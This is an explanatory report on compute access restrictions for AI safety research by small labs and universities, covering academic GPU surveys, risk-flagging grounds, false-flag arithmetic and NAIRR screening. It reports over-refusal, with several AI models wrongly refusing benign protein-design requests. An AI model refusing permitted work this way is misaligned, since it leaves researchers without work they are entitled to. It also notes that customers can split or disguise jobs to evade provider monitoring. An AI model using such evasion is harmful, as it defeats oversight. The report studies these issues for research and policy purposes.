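# Compute access restrictions on safety-relevant AI research and their effect on small labs and universities

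## How small groups get compute, and how little they have

Compute is the processing power that researchers use to train, run and study AI models. It comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and industry now owns much of the most advanced capacity. In this report, a "small group" is a university group, start-up, non-profit or independent researcher without a large cluster. Small groups usually work on machines or models that someone else controls. The supplier can ask who is applying, what the work is about and how much compute it needs, then limit or refuse the request. Compute access restrictions are checks and limits like these. They can cause problems for AI safety research because a request to test whether a model can cause harm may look like preparation to cause it.

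Compute is easier to control in this way than the other ingredients of AI. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are hard to take back once someone has copied them, but chips are physical objects, and their owner can keep people from using them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls this property excludability and adds that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. The paper focuses on governments and very large clusters, but the same principle applies to a university machine room or a cloud provider's sign-up page.

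### Counting compute

Training takes the most compute. It adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a very large body of data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, to adapt it or change a particular behaviour. Running a model, called inference, means giving it inputs and collecting the outputs. To examine a model's internals, researchers record the values that pass through its layers as it runs, and often alter some of them to see how the output changes.

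A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and a computing job's size is its total number of FLOP. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and running one takes about two per parameter for each token processed. Pythia-410M, a small open model, has 410 million parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule puts its training at 6 × (4.1 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^11), or about 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) counted the operations in one training step, scaled that count to the full training run, and estimated 8.2 × 10^20.

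Researchers more often budget in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. The A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, has a rated speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, training Pythia-410M should take one A100 about 31 days. Khandelwal and colleagues, extrapolating from short timed runs, estimated 50 days (1,200 GPU-hours) with the best settings they found and 232 days (nearly 5,600 GPU-hours) with default settings.

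US export rules rate chips rather than the work done on them, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. At 310 trillion 16-bit operations a second, an A100 scores about 4,960. An RTX 3090, a gaming card that many university labs use, scores about 1,120. TPP is relevant to rules about foreign rivals, but it doesn't indicate whether a given research project is dangerous.

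### What safety research needs

Safety-relevant research finds, measures or reduces harm from AI systems, including through tests of dangerous abilities. Some of it runs on a gaming graphics card, but some needs a model that only one company can run.

An interpretability study tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. This requires access to the model's parameters, so a small group will normally use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so it fits in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 3090 with a little room to spare. One to four of these cards, running for several days, should be enough for a modest study.

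Building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, takes a lot of human work but fairly little compute. Running ten thousand questions at a thousand tokens each through the same eight-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is under ten minutes on an A100 at its rated speed and somewhat longer in practice. The compute needed grows with the number and size of the models tested. To test companies' closed models, the group pays per query and needs no GPU. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, warn against calling such studies compute-free, because they may rely heavily on the provider's hardware while reporting none of their own.

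Fine-tuning a mid-sized model takes more compute. A safety group might do it to see how easily a little extra training removes a model's refusals. The chips then have to hold gradients and the optimiser's working data as well as the parameters, which usually requires several GPUs or software techniques that save memory but run more slowly. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) gives an example from outside safety research. It describes a forecasting contest in which one team fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a shared academic machine. GPU time on the machine was capped at roughly 1,200 node-hours in total, or at most about 4,800 GPU-hours with four A100s per node. Another team that used the GPUs never produced a valid entry, mainly because of complications in working with the machine.

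The most demanding case is testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network. The developer usually keeps the model's parameters private, so an outside group has to send its tasks through the developer's interface, often over many steps and repeated attempts. The group needs money to pay for the queries, and it can't run the test without the developer's consent, however many GPUs it has.

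### Where the compute comes from

Small groups have five main ways to get compute, and a different party holds the decision in each.

| Route | What the group gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Own machines | GPUs under a desk or in a university cluster | The group or its institution, which buys the chips and sets the queue |
| Public allocation | A fixed amount of time on a shared machine, for a named project | Programme staff, with reviewers for larger requests |
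| Cloud credit | A prepaid or donated balance with a cloud provider | Whoever pays for the balance, and the provider, which must accept the account |
| Donated cluster | Time on a machine that a company, charity or research collective owns | The owner |
| Model credit | A prepaid or donated balance for querying or fine-tuning a company's model | The model's developer, and the funder where a grant pays |

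Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if the group keeps them busy. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000 in 2024, against about $650,000 to reserve the equivalent from Amazon for five years. But a group that buys needs the money at the start, and US federal grants have become harder to get. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year.

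Members of an institution share the computing hardware it buys. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) reports that a new Austrian academic cluster has 26 accelerators across two sites, including 18 H200s, which are recent data-centre chips. Leading American universities have bigger clusters, typically with a few hundred to a few thousand computing nodes, but *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) still describes universities as considerably less resourced than the national laboratories and industry.

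Public allocations are meant to fill part of that gap. In the United States the main general programme is ACCESS, which the National Science Foundation funds. It approves small first requests quickly and puts large ones through competitive review. Allen and Taufer report that ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions and that the pilot of a newer scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), supported approximately 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. However, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive American class, made up about 71% of users of these national resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Both schemes are also changing, as the award behind ACCESS ends in 2027 and a permanent NAIRR operations centre received its first $35 million only in September 2026. In Europe, publicly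 funded research networks such as SURF in the Netherlands may offer eligible researchers a cheaper and safer alternative to the commercial cloud, according to *PRAISE* (2026), a guide to running AI models for scientists who do not program.

Renting has become affordable at small scale. *AquiLLM* (2026) puts the cost of running a system on a single H100, another data-centre chip, at several hundred to a few thousand dollars a month from a specialist cloud company, at September 2026 prices. That figure excludes storage, networking and staff time. The researchers paid no direct cloud charges because they had an ACCESS allocation. Larger jobs are what small groups can't afford, since a job on 64 such chips costs 64 times as much.

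Donations are the least formal way to get compute. *Alignment researchers how useful is extra compute for you*, an older post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, asked researchers how much extra compute would speed up their work and offered compute time from EleutherAI, a non-profit research collective, with as little bureaucracy as possible. Such an arrangement can be quick, but it depends on the goodwill of one owner. There are few public figures on the amount of donated compute or model credits. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) reports that the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Energy have begun partnerships with model providers so that researchers can pay for queries through their grants. An academic submission to the United Kingdom's *Future of compute review* had proposed similar access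 to trained models, alongside more computing time for universities.

### How much academics have

Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey is the first part of *$100K or 100 Days*, by Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University, who circulated it for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The questions covered what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned.

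Respondents usually had four GPUs for some days at a time. Better supplied respondents could keep four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. One in ten had access to H100s, the newest data-centre chips at the time. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three or lower out of five. One person described waits of up to two or three days for a GPU. 41% said that their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train however long they wait. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster at all, only a desktop with four gaming cards.

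The fifty respondents were volunteers found through social media, so they cannot represent academia as a whole, and people unhappy with their cluster may have been more likely to respond. The responses are also two and a half years old. Still, four GPUs can do more than one might expect. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s could reproduce Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, in 18 days. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days.

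An earlier survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seems to contradict all this. CSET concluded that academic and industry researchers report "similar levels of hardware use". Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024, *Resource Democratization*) collected addresses for 27,172 authors with American affiliations at leading AI venues, and for 3,894 people in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial replies, mostly in June 2022, from under 2% of the pool. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the public archive of the questionnaire and code, shows that the centre's 2023 report and the conference paper use the same replies, so they count as one piece of evidence.

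Gelles and colleagues asked how many GPU-hours went into each respondent's most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly in GPU-hours (p = 0.200), although academics had spent significantly less money. The difference in spending may mean little, because people who use a machine the university has already bought may well report the cost as zero. 82% of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of industry researchers.

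Measuring compute in GPU-hours explains much of the apparent conflict with the Brown survey. Four GPUs running for 16 days use the same number of GPU-hours as 64 GPUs running for one day. An academic with four GPUs can therefore match an industry researcher on total hours but still be unable to fit a large model into memory or get a result before a deadline. GPU-hours also don't reflect the quality of the chip, as Gelles and colleagues themselves point out. An hour on an A100 delivers more than four times as many operations as an hour on an RTX 3090.

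The two groups of respondents also differed. CSET surveyed American researchers in robotics, vision, language and other fields before the release of ChatGPT. Most of its industry respondents were probably not training the largest models, so their average is a poor guide to the few researchers with the most compute. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) found that 15 of the 229 language researchers who gave a number had access to more than 100 GPUs each, and together had 85.6% of the total. The 87.8% of researchers with the fewest GPUs shared 9.7%.

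Survey data on start-ups is limited. The CSET team told AIhub that one of its two industry lists consisted mainly of start-up employees, but only 17 of the people who completed the survey worked at a company with fewer than 50 staff. In Lee and colleagues' sample, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU numbers but also the least trouble running their experiments, perhaps because they choose projects that fit their hardware. Limited compute may therefore affect small companies differently than it affects universities.

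A newer study of published papers found a similar figure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combined a survey of 229 first authors with data on 5,889 papers about large general-purpose models, accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while a few enormous projects raised the mean to 46. GPU counts showed no consistent pattern across academia and industry, but industry dominated the top of the range when the counts were converted into operations per second, which fits the explanation that the sectors differ in chip quality. Papers on security, the category closest to safety research, had a lower median than the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant.

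Published GPU counts are probably too low. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper's count with its author's own answer, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper disclosed, and 15% reported using fewer.

Chen and colleagues studied 13,921 papers from three language-technology conferences, with coverage up to 2025. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two, just over half used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more. Median capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly what four A100s provide. Newer chips account for much of that rise, but papers also used more GPUs. In 2020, 49.5% of the papers with a count used only one or two, and configurations of three to eight have become more common since. Notable AI models now come mostly from industry, which produced nearly 90% of them in 2024,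 according to figures quoted by Allen and Taufer. The research institute Epoch AI identified none from academia that year.

How much a lack of compute holds research back is less certain than the complaints suggest. In CSET's survey, 90% of respondents called specialised knowledge and talent very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half would hire people first and a fifth would buy compute. Chen and colleagues found that the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of the reported GPU capability in 2020–2023 but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Tenfold more capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in citation rank. However, citation data omit studies that groups abandoned because they lacked chips. Gelles and colleagues did find that the heaviest users of compute,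 especially academics, worried most about future access. Four GPUs may well be enough for a safety group working on small open models, but they would be too few for a study that has to train at scale.

### Shortage and refusal

None of these surveys shows how much of the shortfall comes from screening, meaning any check that decides whether a supplier grants a request and on what terms. Khandelwal and colleagues print all 19 of their questions, which cover chips, waiting times, networking and money. Only an open question at the end gave respondents a chance to report that a supplier had turned down a request. Gelles and colleagues asked how often people had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because of insufficient compute, but that question doesn't separate researchers who were refused compute on grounds of risk from those who lacked it for other reasons.

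Suppose two university groups plan the same study of how fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. One asks a public programme for 5,000 GPU-hours and gets 500 because the machine is oversubscribed. The other has money in a cloud account, but the provider suspends the account after an automatic check flags the work. Neither group publishes, and an outsider counting papers can't tell the two cases apart. A larger public machine would help the first group. It might do nothing for the second, which needs a reason for the decision and someone to appeal to, or a supplier willing to vet the project and allow it.

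Rules aimed at foreign rivals exclude customers on separate grounds. They depend on where the customer is or who owns it, so they can still apply to a harmless, well-funded project. Only the government that wrote the rule can grant a licence or change it.

A shortage of compute and unease about a topic can both contribute to the same refusal. A programme without enough machine time has to rank its applicants, and a reviewer who is uneasy about a topic can give it a low score. The applicant then receives the same letter as everyone else who was turned down. A group may also stop asking, because it expects a refusal or knows it could never afford the full experiment, and then no supplier has any record of it. When a group does ask, only the supplier's own records can show whether the supplier would have granted the request if it had capacity to spare, and only if they include what each group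 asked for, what it got and why the two differed.

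## What makes a research project count as high-risk

A supplier can judge a project's risk by the subject of the work, the amount of compute, which person or institution is asking, and how a job or account behaves once it is running. Any of these can lead to a flag (a mark that sends a request, account or job to extra review), a limit or a refusal. The four grounds draw on different information, so a project can look alarming on one and ordinary on another.

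### The case for flagging

Some research produces tools that attackers can use. A program that finds security flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Researchers who study deception in AI sometimes train a misaligned test model, deliberately giving it a bad goal to find out whether their methods can detect it. If that model leaks, other people can use it for their own purposes.

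The evidence is most specific in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) collects results suggesting that virus data makes AI models more capable with viruses. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its training data left out viral proteins. The genome model Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of human-infecting viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Several members of Bloomfield's team then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses, which made it better at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity. That ability could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

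Monitoring access to compute is a practical way to identify high-risk projects. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers should help governments oversee the most powerful AI systems, much as banks already check their customers and airlines their passengers. The computing clusters that train these systems are easy to detect, measure and withhold. Providers also deal with a research group before it has published its method or released its model.

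A flag may be only a small burden on researchers if it leads to nothing more than a question. Companies that make DNA to order already send sensitive requests to a human reviewer, and most legitimate groups could presumably explain their work. If the harm in view is a pandemic, stopping one attacker would justify a great many such conversations. But this works only if the supplier can recognise the dangerous project and the attacker needs a supplier.

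### The subject

A subject flag marks a project as high-risk because of its topic. The obvious topics are pathogens, cyber-attacks and deliberately misaligned models. The supplier learns the topic from an application form, or from prompts and training files if it runs the model itself. Subject flags catch hazardous work that a group describes openly, including work by well-meaning people who haven't considered how others might use it.

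Subject flags miss applicants who lie on the form and harmful projects on everyday subjects. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) points out that scripts for telephone fraud and harmless telemarketing may sound very similar. Subject flags also catch defensive research, because people who develop vaccines or patch servers use much the same vocabulary as attackers.

A more exact definition of the subject would help. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it.

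| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern | All biological data outside the levels below |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Genome sequences, protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Measurements of which hosts and tissues a virus can infect |
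| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Laboratory tests of those properties, transmission rates linked to variants |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Sequences of variants with demonstrated gains in transmissibility, virulence or immune escape |

Controls would tighten with each level. BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would carry no restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant current outbreak. A supplier that used the levels could ask a group which data it planned to train on, which is easier to check than what the group intends.

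Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels hypotheses for further testing. The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of a virus's behaviour to predict that behaviour. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, data from a low level could give a model the abilities that restrictions on higher-level data are meant to prevent. The scheme also covers only pathogen data, so it can't be used to judge a hacking tool or a misaligned test model.

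### The amount of compute

A compute flag applies when a request, or a customer's total use, passes a set threshold. It catches very large training runs, where Heim and colleagues expect new abilities and new risks to appear first. It is also hard to evade, because a next-generation model usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one. A developer trying to stay under a threshold set just above current models would have to split the work among more than ten large providers.

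A compute threshold does not catch harm that needs little compute. Puri, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, simulated four kinds of harmful campaign, each at the scale of a real case, and estimated that they would need little compute. One case was a 2015 fraud in which people impersonated employees of the networking company Ubiquiti by email, and the company lost more than $46 million. Another was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets over two weeks around the Brexit referendum. The other two were DeepNude, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and telephone scams that use a cloned voice.

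Puri broke each campaign into steps, such as writing one post or generating one image. Small open models then carried out these steps on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, while a profiling tool counted the operations and the memory traffic. The speed a campaign needs is its total number of operations divided by the time available:

required speed = (operations for text + operations for images + operations for audio) ÷ duration

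Many of the inputs for the historical cases are uncertain, so Puri drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated the calculation many times. For the Brexit network, the ranges were 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, a model of 2 to 30 billion parameters, and a duration of 15 to 30 days. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results, then widened that range tenfold in both directions to allow for uncounted work, such as looking up victims online, which would raise the estimate, and more efficient software, which would lower it.

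A large part of each range fell within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper bounds, and Puri put their second-hand price in the thousands of dollars. The rule of thumb of two FLOP per parameter per token gives 100,000 × 100 × 2 × (3 × 10^10), or 6 × 10^17 FLOP, for the largest Brexit network in the simulation. The typical academic's four GPUs would finish that in about eight minutes if they were A100s running at their rated speed.

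Puri then estimated the compute behind five ordinary business and academic jobs, some by direct measurement and some from hardware reports.

| Ordinary job | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls in a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Checking a day's email for fraud in a 1,000-person organisation | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car over four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
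| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

According to Puri, every one of these jobs takes more compute than any of the campaigns. The estimates don't support this for the two smallest jobs, since by the rule of thumb even the smallest Brexit network needs about 10^16 FLOP. The email figure also seems to be wrong, because 1,000 employees times 100 emails times 100 tokens is ten million tokens, not 800,000. Correcting it raises that job to about 10^16 FLOP, the same as the smallest Brexit network. Puri also uses the word "overlap", which describes the comparison better.

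A compute limit low enough to block disinformation campaigns would also block a great deal of routine science and commerce, because the two use overlapping amounts of compute. A limit of 10^17 FLOP, for example, would allow a small disinformation network but block the protein study. Puri estimates that the compute used for that study could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, counting images, tokens of text and words of cloned speech.

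This result assumes models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri accepts that nobody has fully shown that such models could carry out the campaigns. They are probably getting closer. Among more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, the size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, although developers may have tuned some of those models to the tests. The simulations cover only generating text, images and speech, so they don't show how much compute it would take to design a pathogen or break into a network. Puri also grants that compute limits can still restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance.

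The size thresholds in existing rules are far higher than anything in these simulations. The EU's AI Act sets its systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the US threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 2,400 A100s. A small group will rarely come near either figure, so if a supplier flags its work as dangerous, the reason will usually be something other than size.

### The person or institution

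A supplier can also flag a request because of who is making it. The supplier may check a customer's identity, employer and past conduct, or who ultimately owns a company. These checks catch people who have abused a service before, customers on sanctions lists and some people who use false names. Cloud providers already hold much of the necessary information, including billing addresses, payment details and the IP addresses customers log in from.

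Customers can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues note that websites already claim to generate convincing photographs of identity documents. For the riskiest customers, they suggest adopting the enhanced checks that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Such checks may be workable for the few firms that train frontier models, but they seem impractical for every doctoral student with a cloud account.

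Even a perfect identity check would miss malicious people who work at a respected institution or have no record yet. It would also count against applicants without much of a track record, such as independent researchers and new companies. Affiliation with a well-known university is useful because it gives the supplier someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular experiment is safe.

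Safety screening and trade rules aimed at foreign rivals rely on the same identity checks. If a supplier records every refusal only as "identity check failed", no one can tell from the records which of the two was the reason.

### The behaviour of a job or account

Suppliers can raise behaviour flags after granting access, based on what the customer does. These flags can catch a stolen account, or a customer whose job doesn't match the description on the form. For biological databases, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country, or heavy copying in the week before someone leaves an employer. Software can spot all of these without reading the data. They add that providers still lack good records of normal activity, without which such a system will raise false alarms. Even with such records, researchers are hard to monitor this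 way because their use jumps before deadlines and they log in from conferences abroad.

The main technical question in *Governing Through the Cloud* is how much a cloud provider can see of a computing job. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. For billing, providers record which chips a customer has and for how long. To maintain their machines, they also track power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't normally keep or inspect the customer's code or data.

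A provider can use these records to estimate how much compute a customer has used. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the time in use and an assumed level of utilisation. Eight A100s running for ten days at 40% utilisation perform 8 × (3.1 × 10^14) × 864,000 × 0.4, or about 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is slightly more than it takes to train Pythia-410M, but the customer could also have used it to train several smaller models or answer queries. Counters on the chips give a more precise total.

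The provider may also be able to tell what type of job is running. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet, while running a finished model for users produces different patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. They doubt that a commercial cloud could match this, since researchers in such experiments mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

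A compute provider cannot tell a project's purpose from its power use and network traffic. A team that fine-tunes a model to lie, to test a lie detector, produces much the same patterns as a company fine-tuning a customer-service assistant of the same size. To tell them apart, the provider would have to read the training data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. Some chips have a protected area that might one day let customers prove a chosen fact about a job, such as which dataset they used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

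Customers can also disguise a job by changing how it runs, at some loss of efficiency, or by dividing it between providers. Heim and colleagues would accept these gaps for small jobs, since they deliberately limit their scheme to the few customers who could build a frontier model. However, they warn that compliance costs could keep smaller companies out of the market.

### Two hard cases

A university team might want to test whether a chatbot can help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. It would write several hundred questions, put them to different models and have virologists score the answers. Judged by subject, the project looks about as risky as possible, because the questions have to resemble those of a person seeking dangerous help. The Biosecurity Data Levels would class it as less risky, since the team isn't training anything on virus data. The project also needs very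 little compute. The university's name counts in the team's favour, unless a student runs the test from a personal account. A burst of hazardous questions from one account could well trigger a behaviour flag at the company that runs the model. If the team uses an open-weight model on rented chips, the cloud provider sees only a short, unremarkable job.

Blocking this team would also have a downside for safety. In 2023, researchers reported that students without expertise had used chatbots to get suggestions for possible pandemic pathogens, and ways of making them, in under an hour. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes that exercise as the standard empirical reason for putting biology filters on models. Developers need more such studies to know where filters belong.

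The second case is a two-person start-up whose software reads other programs, looks for security flaws and writes a working attack to confirm each one. The work involves cyber-attack by any definition. The finished tool would help companies repair their systems, but it would also help criminals break into them. The work needs only modest compute, whether the founders rent a few GPUs or pay for queries to a company's model. An identity check would show that the founders are real people with no record of abuse and no institution behind them.

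The provider can learn more from behaviour here than in the virology case. If the tool attacks copies of programs inside a sealed test environment, the provider will see little traffic leaving that environment. If the tool probes thousands of machines elsewhere on the internet, the provider can see where the traffic goes but not whether the machines' owners agreed to the test, so it has to ask the founders for proof of permission.

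The university's project and the two-person start-up's would both be flagged for their subject, not for the compute they use. They differ most clearly in the identity check, because only the university has a reputation to offer. Yet the start-up's tool for finding flaws would be just as dangerous if a large security company built it.

### How many flags are false

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a fairly accurate screen flags will be harmless. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its screen catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The screen flags 9 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty is correct, and it misses one harmful request. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

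A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the supplier runs another screen with the same error rates on the 509 flagged requests. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, about 8 true flags and 25 false ones remain. In practice, the errors may well be related. The virology team's questions could trip both a pathogen filter and a monitor for unusual activity, and the second flag would then add little evidence.

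Whether 500 false flags are tolerable depends on what each one triggers. A flag that leads to a few emails is a nuisance, but one that suspends an account can stop a small group's project. The choice of response matters more with automated scoring, which can halt work before anyone reviews it. Bloomfield and colleagues include automated scoring among their proposed tools but warn that it may unduly block legitimate work unless false positives are rare.

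Measured refusal rates in biology vary greatly. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, grouped in threes that shared a task but differed in target. In one group, the task was to design a protein that binds tightly to an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin on a US list of controlled agents. Every model received each request five times, and a panel of other AI models judged whether each response was a refusal.

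The models refused 20.0% of the benign requests, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones. Refusal rates on benign requests ranged from 0% to 91.5% across models. Grok 4.20 separated the benign and dual-use requests comparatively well, refusing 3.0% of the former and 81.7% of the latter. Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, both refused every dual-use request, but the share of benign requests wrongly refused rose from 33.3% to 76.6% with the new version.

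Some of the dual-use refusals may also be wrongful, because those requests kept a legitimate research setting and a protein that binds a toxin might neutralise it. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 requests with openly harmful aims and no protective purpose. Eight models refused at least 95% of these, but Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B refused only about 1%. These three models had also refused almost no benign requests, so a low rate of false refusals can mean that a model screens very little.

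These refusals came from models, and a supplier deciding on a request for compute would have more information. The test requests named no researcher or institution, so they mainly show how screening performs when it is based only on a project's subject. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company that sells AI tools for biology, which gives them an interest in fewer refusals, although they published the main set of requests and the code.

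Small open models can be just as erratic. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (Turner, 2026) describes BioRefusalAudit, a weekend project that tested five of them. Models from the Qwen and Phi-3 families marked 83% to 87% of benign biology as hazardous. Gemma 4 refused 65 of 75 requests in its usual chat format and none of them without it, which suggests that the formatting affected its refusals as much as the biology did. A project of that size can't establish general rates, but its results are a reason to test a small model before using it as a cheap screen.

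In the invented example, replacing the 5% with Grok 4.20's rate on benign requests would produce about 300 false flags, and using Claude Opus 4.7's rate would produce about 7,650. A supplier can't use either number to predict results for cyber-security projects or misaligned test models, because the language and tools are different. A screen that works tolerably on protein design would need to be tested again on those projects.

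## Screening in public and donated compute schemes

Public and donated compute schemes check applications mainly for merit, feasibility and fit with the scheme's purpose. The largest American scheme for AI, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has treated safety as a reason to grant compute, and its published review criteria don't include whether a project could be dangerous. A small group can still fail at several stages before getting compute, mostly for reasons unrelated to risk.

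The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads NAIRR, which began as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR provides time on federally funded computers, along with cloud credits, model credits and software from companies and non-profits.

### One application to NAIRR

The university group that wants 5,000 GPU-hours to study how fine-tuning removes safeguards must first show that it is eligible. Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation that is physically based in the United States. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government bodies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. NAIRR also won't consider a request unless the applicant uses an institutional email address, which rules out Gmail accounts. The university group meets these requirements easily, but an independent researcher with no institution does not,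 however harmless the project. A start-up without a federal grant is also ineligible if the provider applies Argonne's list strictly.

Applicants then submit a proposal of up to three pages. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists its four parts: the scientific goal, an estimate of the compute and storage needed, the technical support required, and the team's experience. Reviewers score the proposal on six criteria: its fit with NAIRR's focus areas, how soon the work can start, whether the method is feasible, whether the group needs NAIRR's machines, what the team knows, and whether the compute and storage estimate is sound.

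Groups that already have a grant have an advantage in screening. Applicants declare any related funding and cite earlier peer review of their method, and Dahan and colleagues list failure to show scientific merit or prior review as a common pitfall. A group whose work no funder has reviewed probably has to make the scientific case and justify its numbers in the same three pages.

Reviewers check compute estimates closely. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) compares reviewing an estimate to grading a maths problem. In one of its weaker examples, the applicant asks for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100s per node, which is 72,000 GPU-hours. The experiments cited in support total 5,000 to 5,600. NAIRR's catalogue lists 48 A100s for the machine, so the request would have filled all of them for two months.

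One example request marked as excellent starts from a measurement of about 500 A100-hours per training run. The team plans 200 runs, split between GPUs and another type of AI chip. It requests 50,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for 100 runs if half of them use GPUs. The typical academic's four GPUs would take about 17 months to do that much work. A second excellent example prices 50 million input tokens at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million, but gives the monthly total as $1,335 instead of $1,375. Reviewers seem to care more about being able to follow the calculation than about small errors in it.

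Reviewers also look for experience at the proposed scale, which is hard to get without a large machine. NAIRR's Start-Up requests, which are for starting a project and not for start-up companies, partly solve this problem. The applicant fills in an online form, can add one page of explanation, and gets a decision within two weeks. The allocation covers one machine or service for up to three months. The group in this example could use one to time a few fine-tuning runs, then multiply those times to estimate the compute for its full request.

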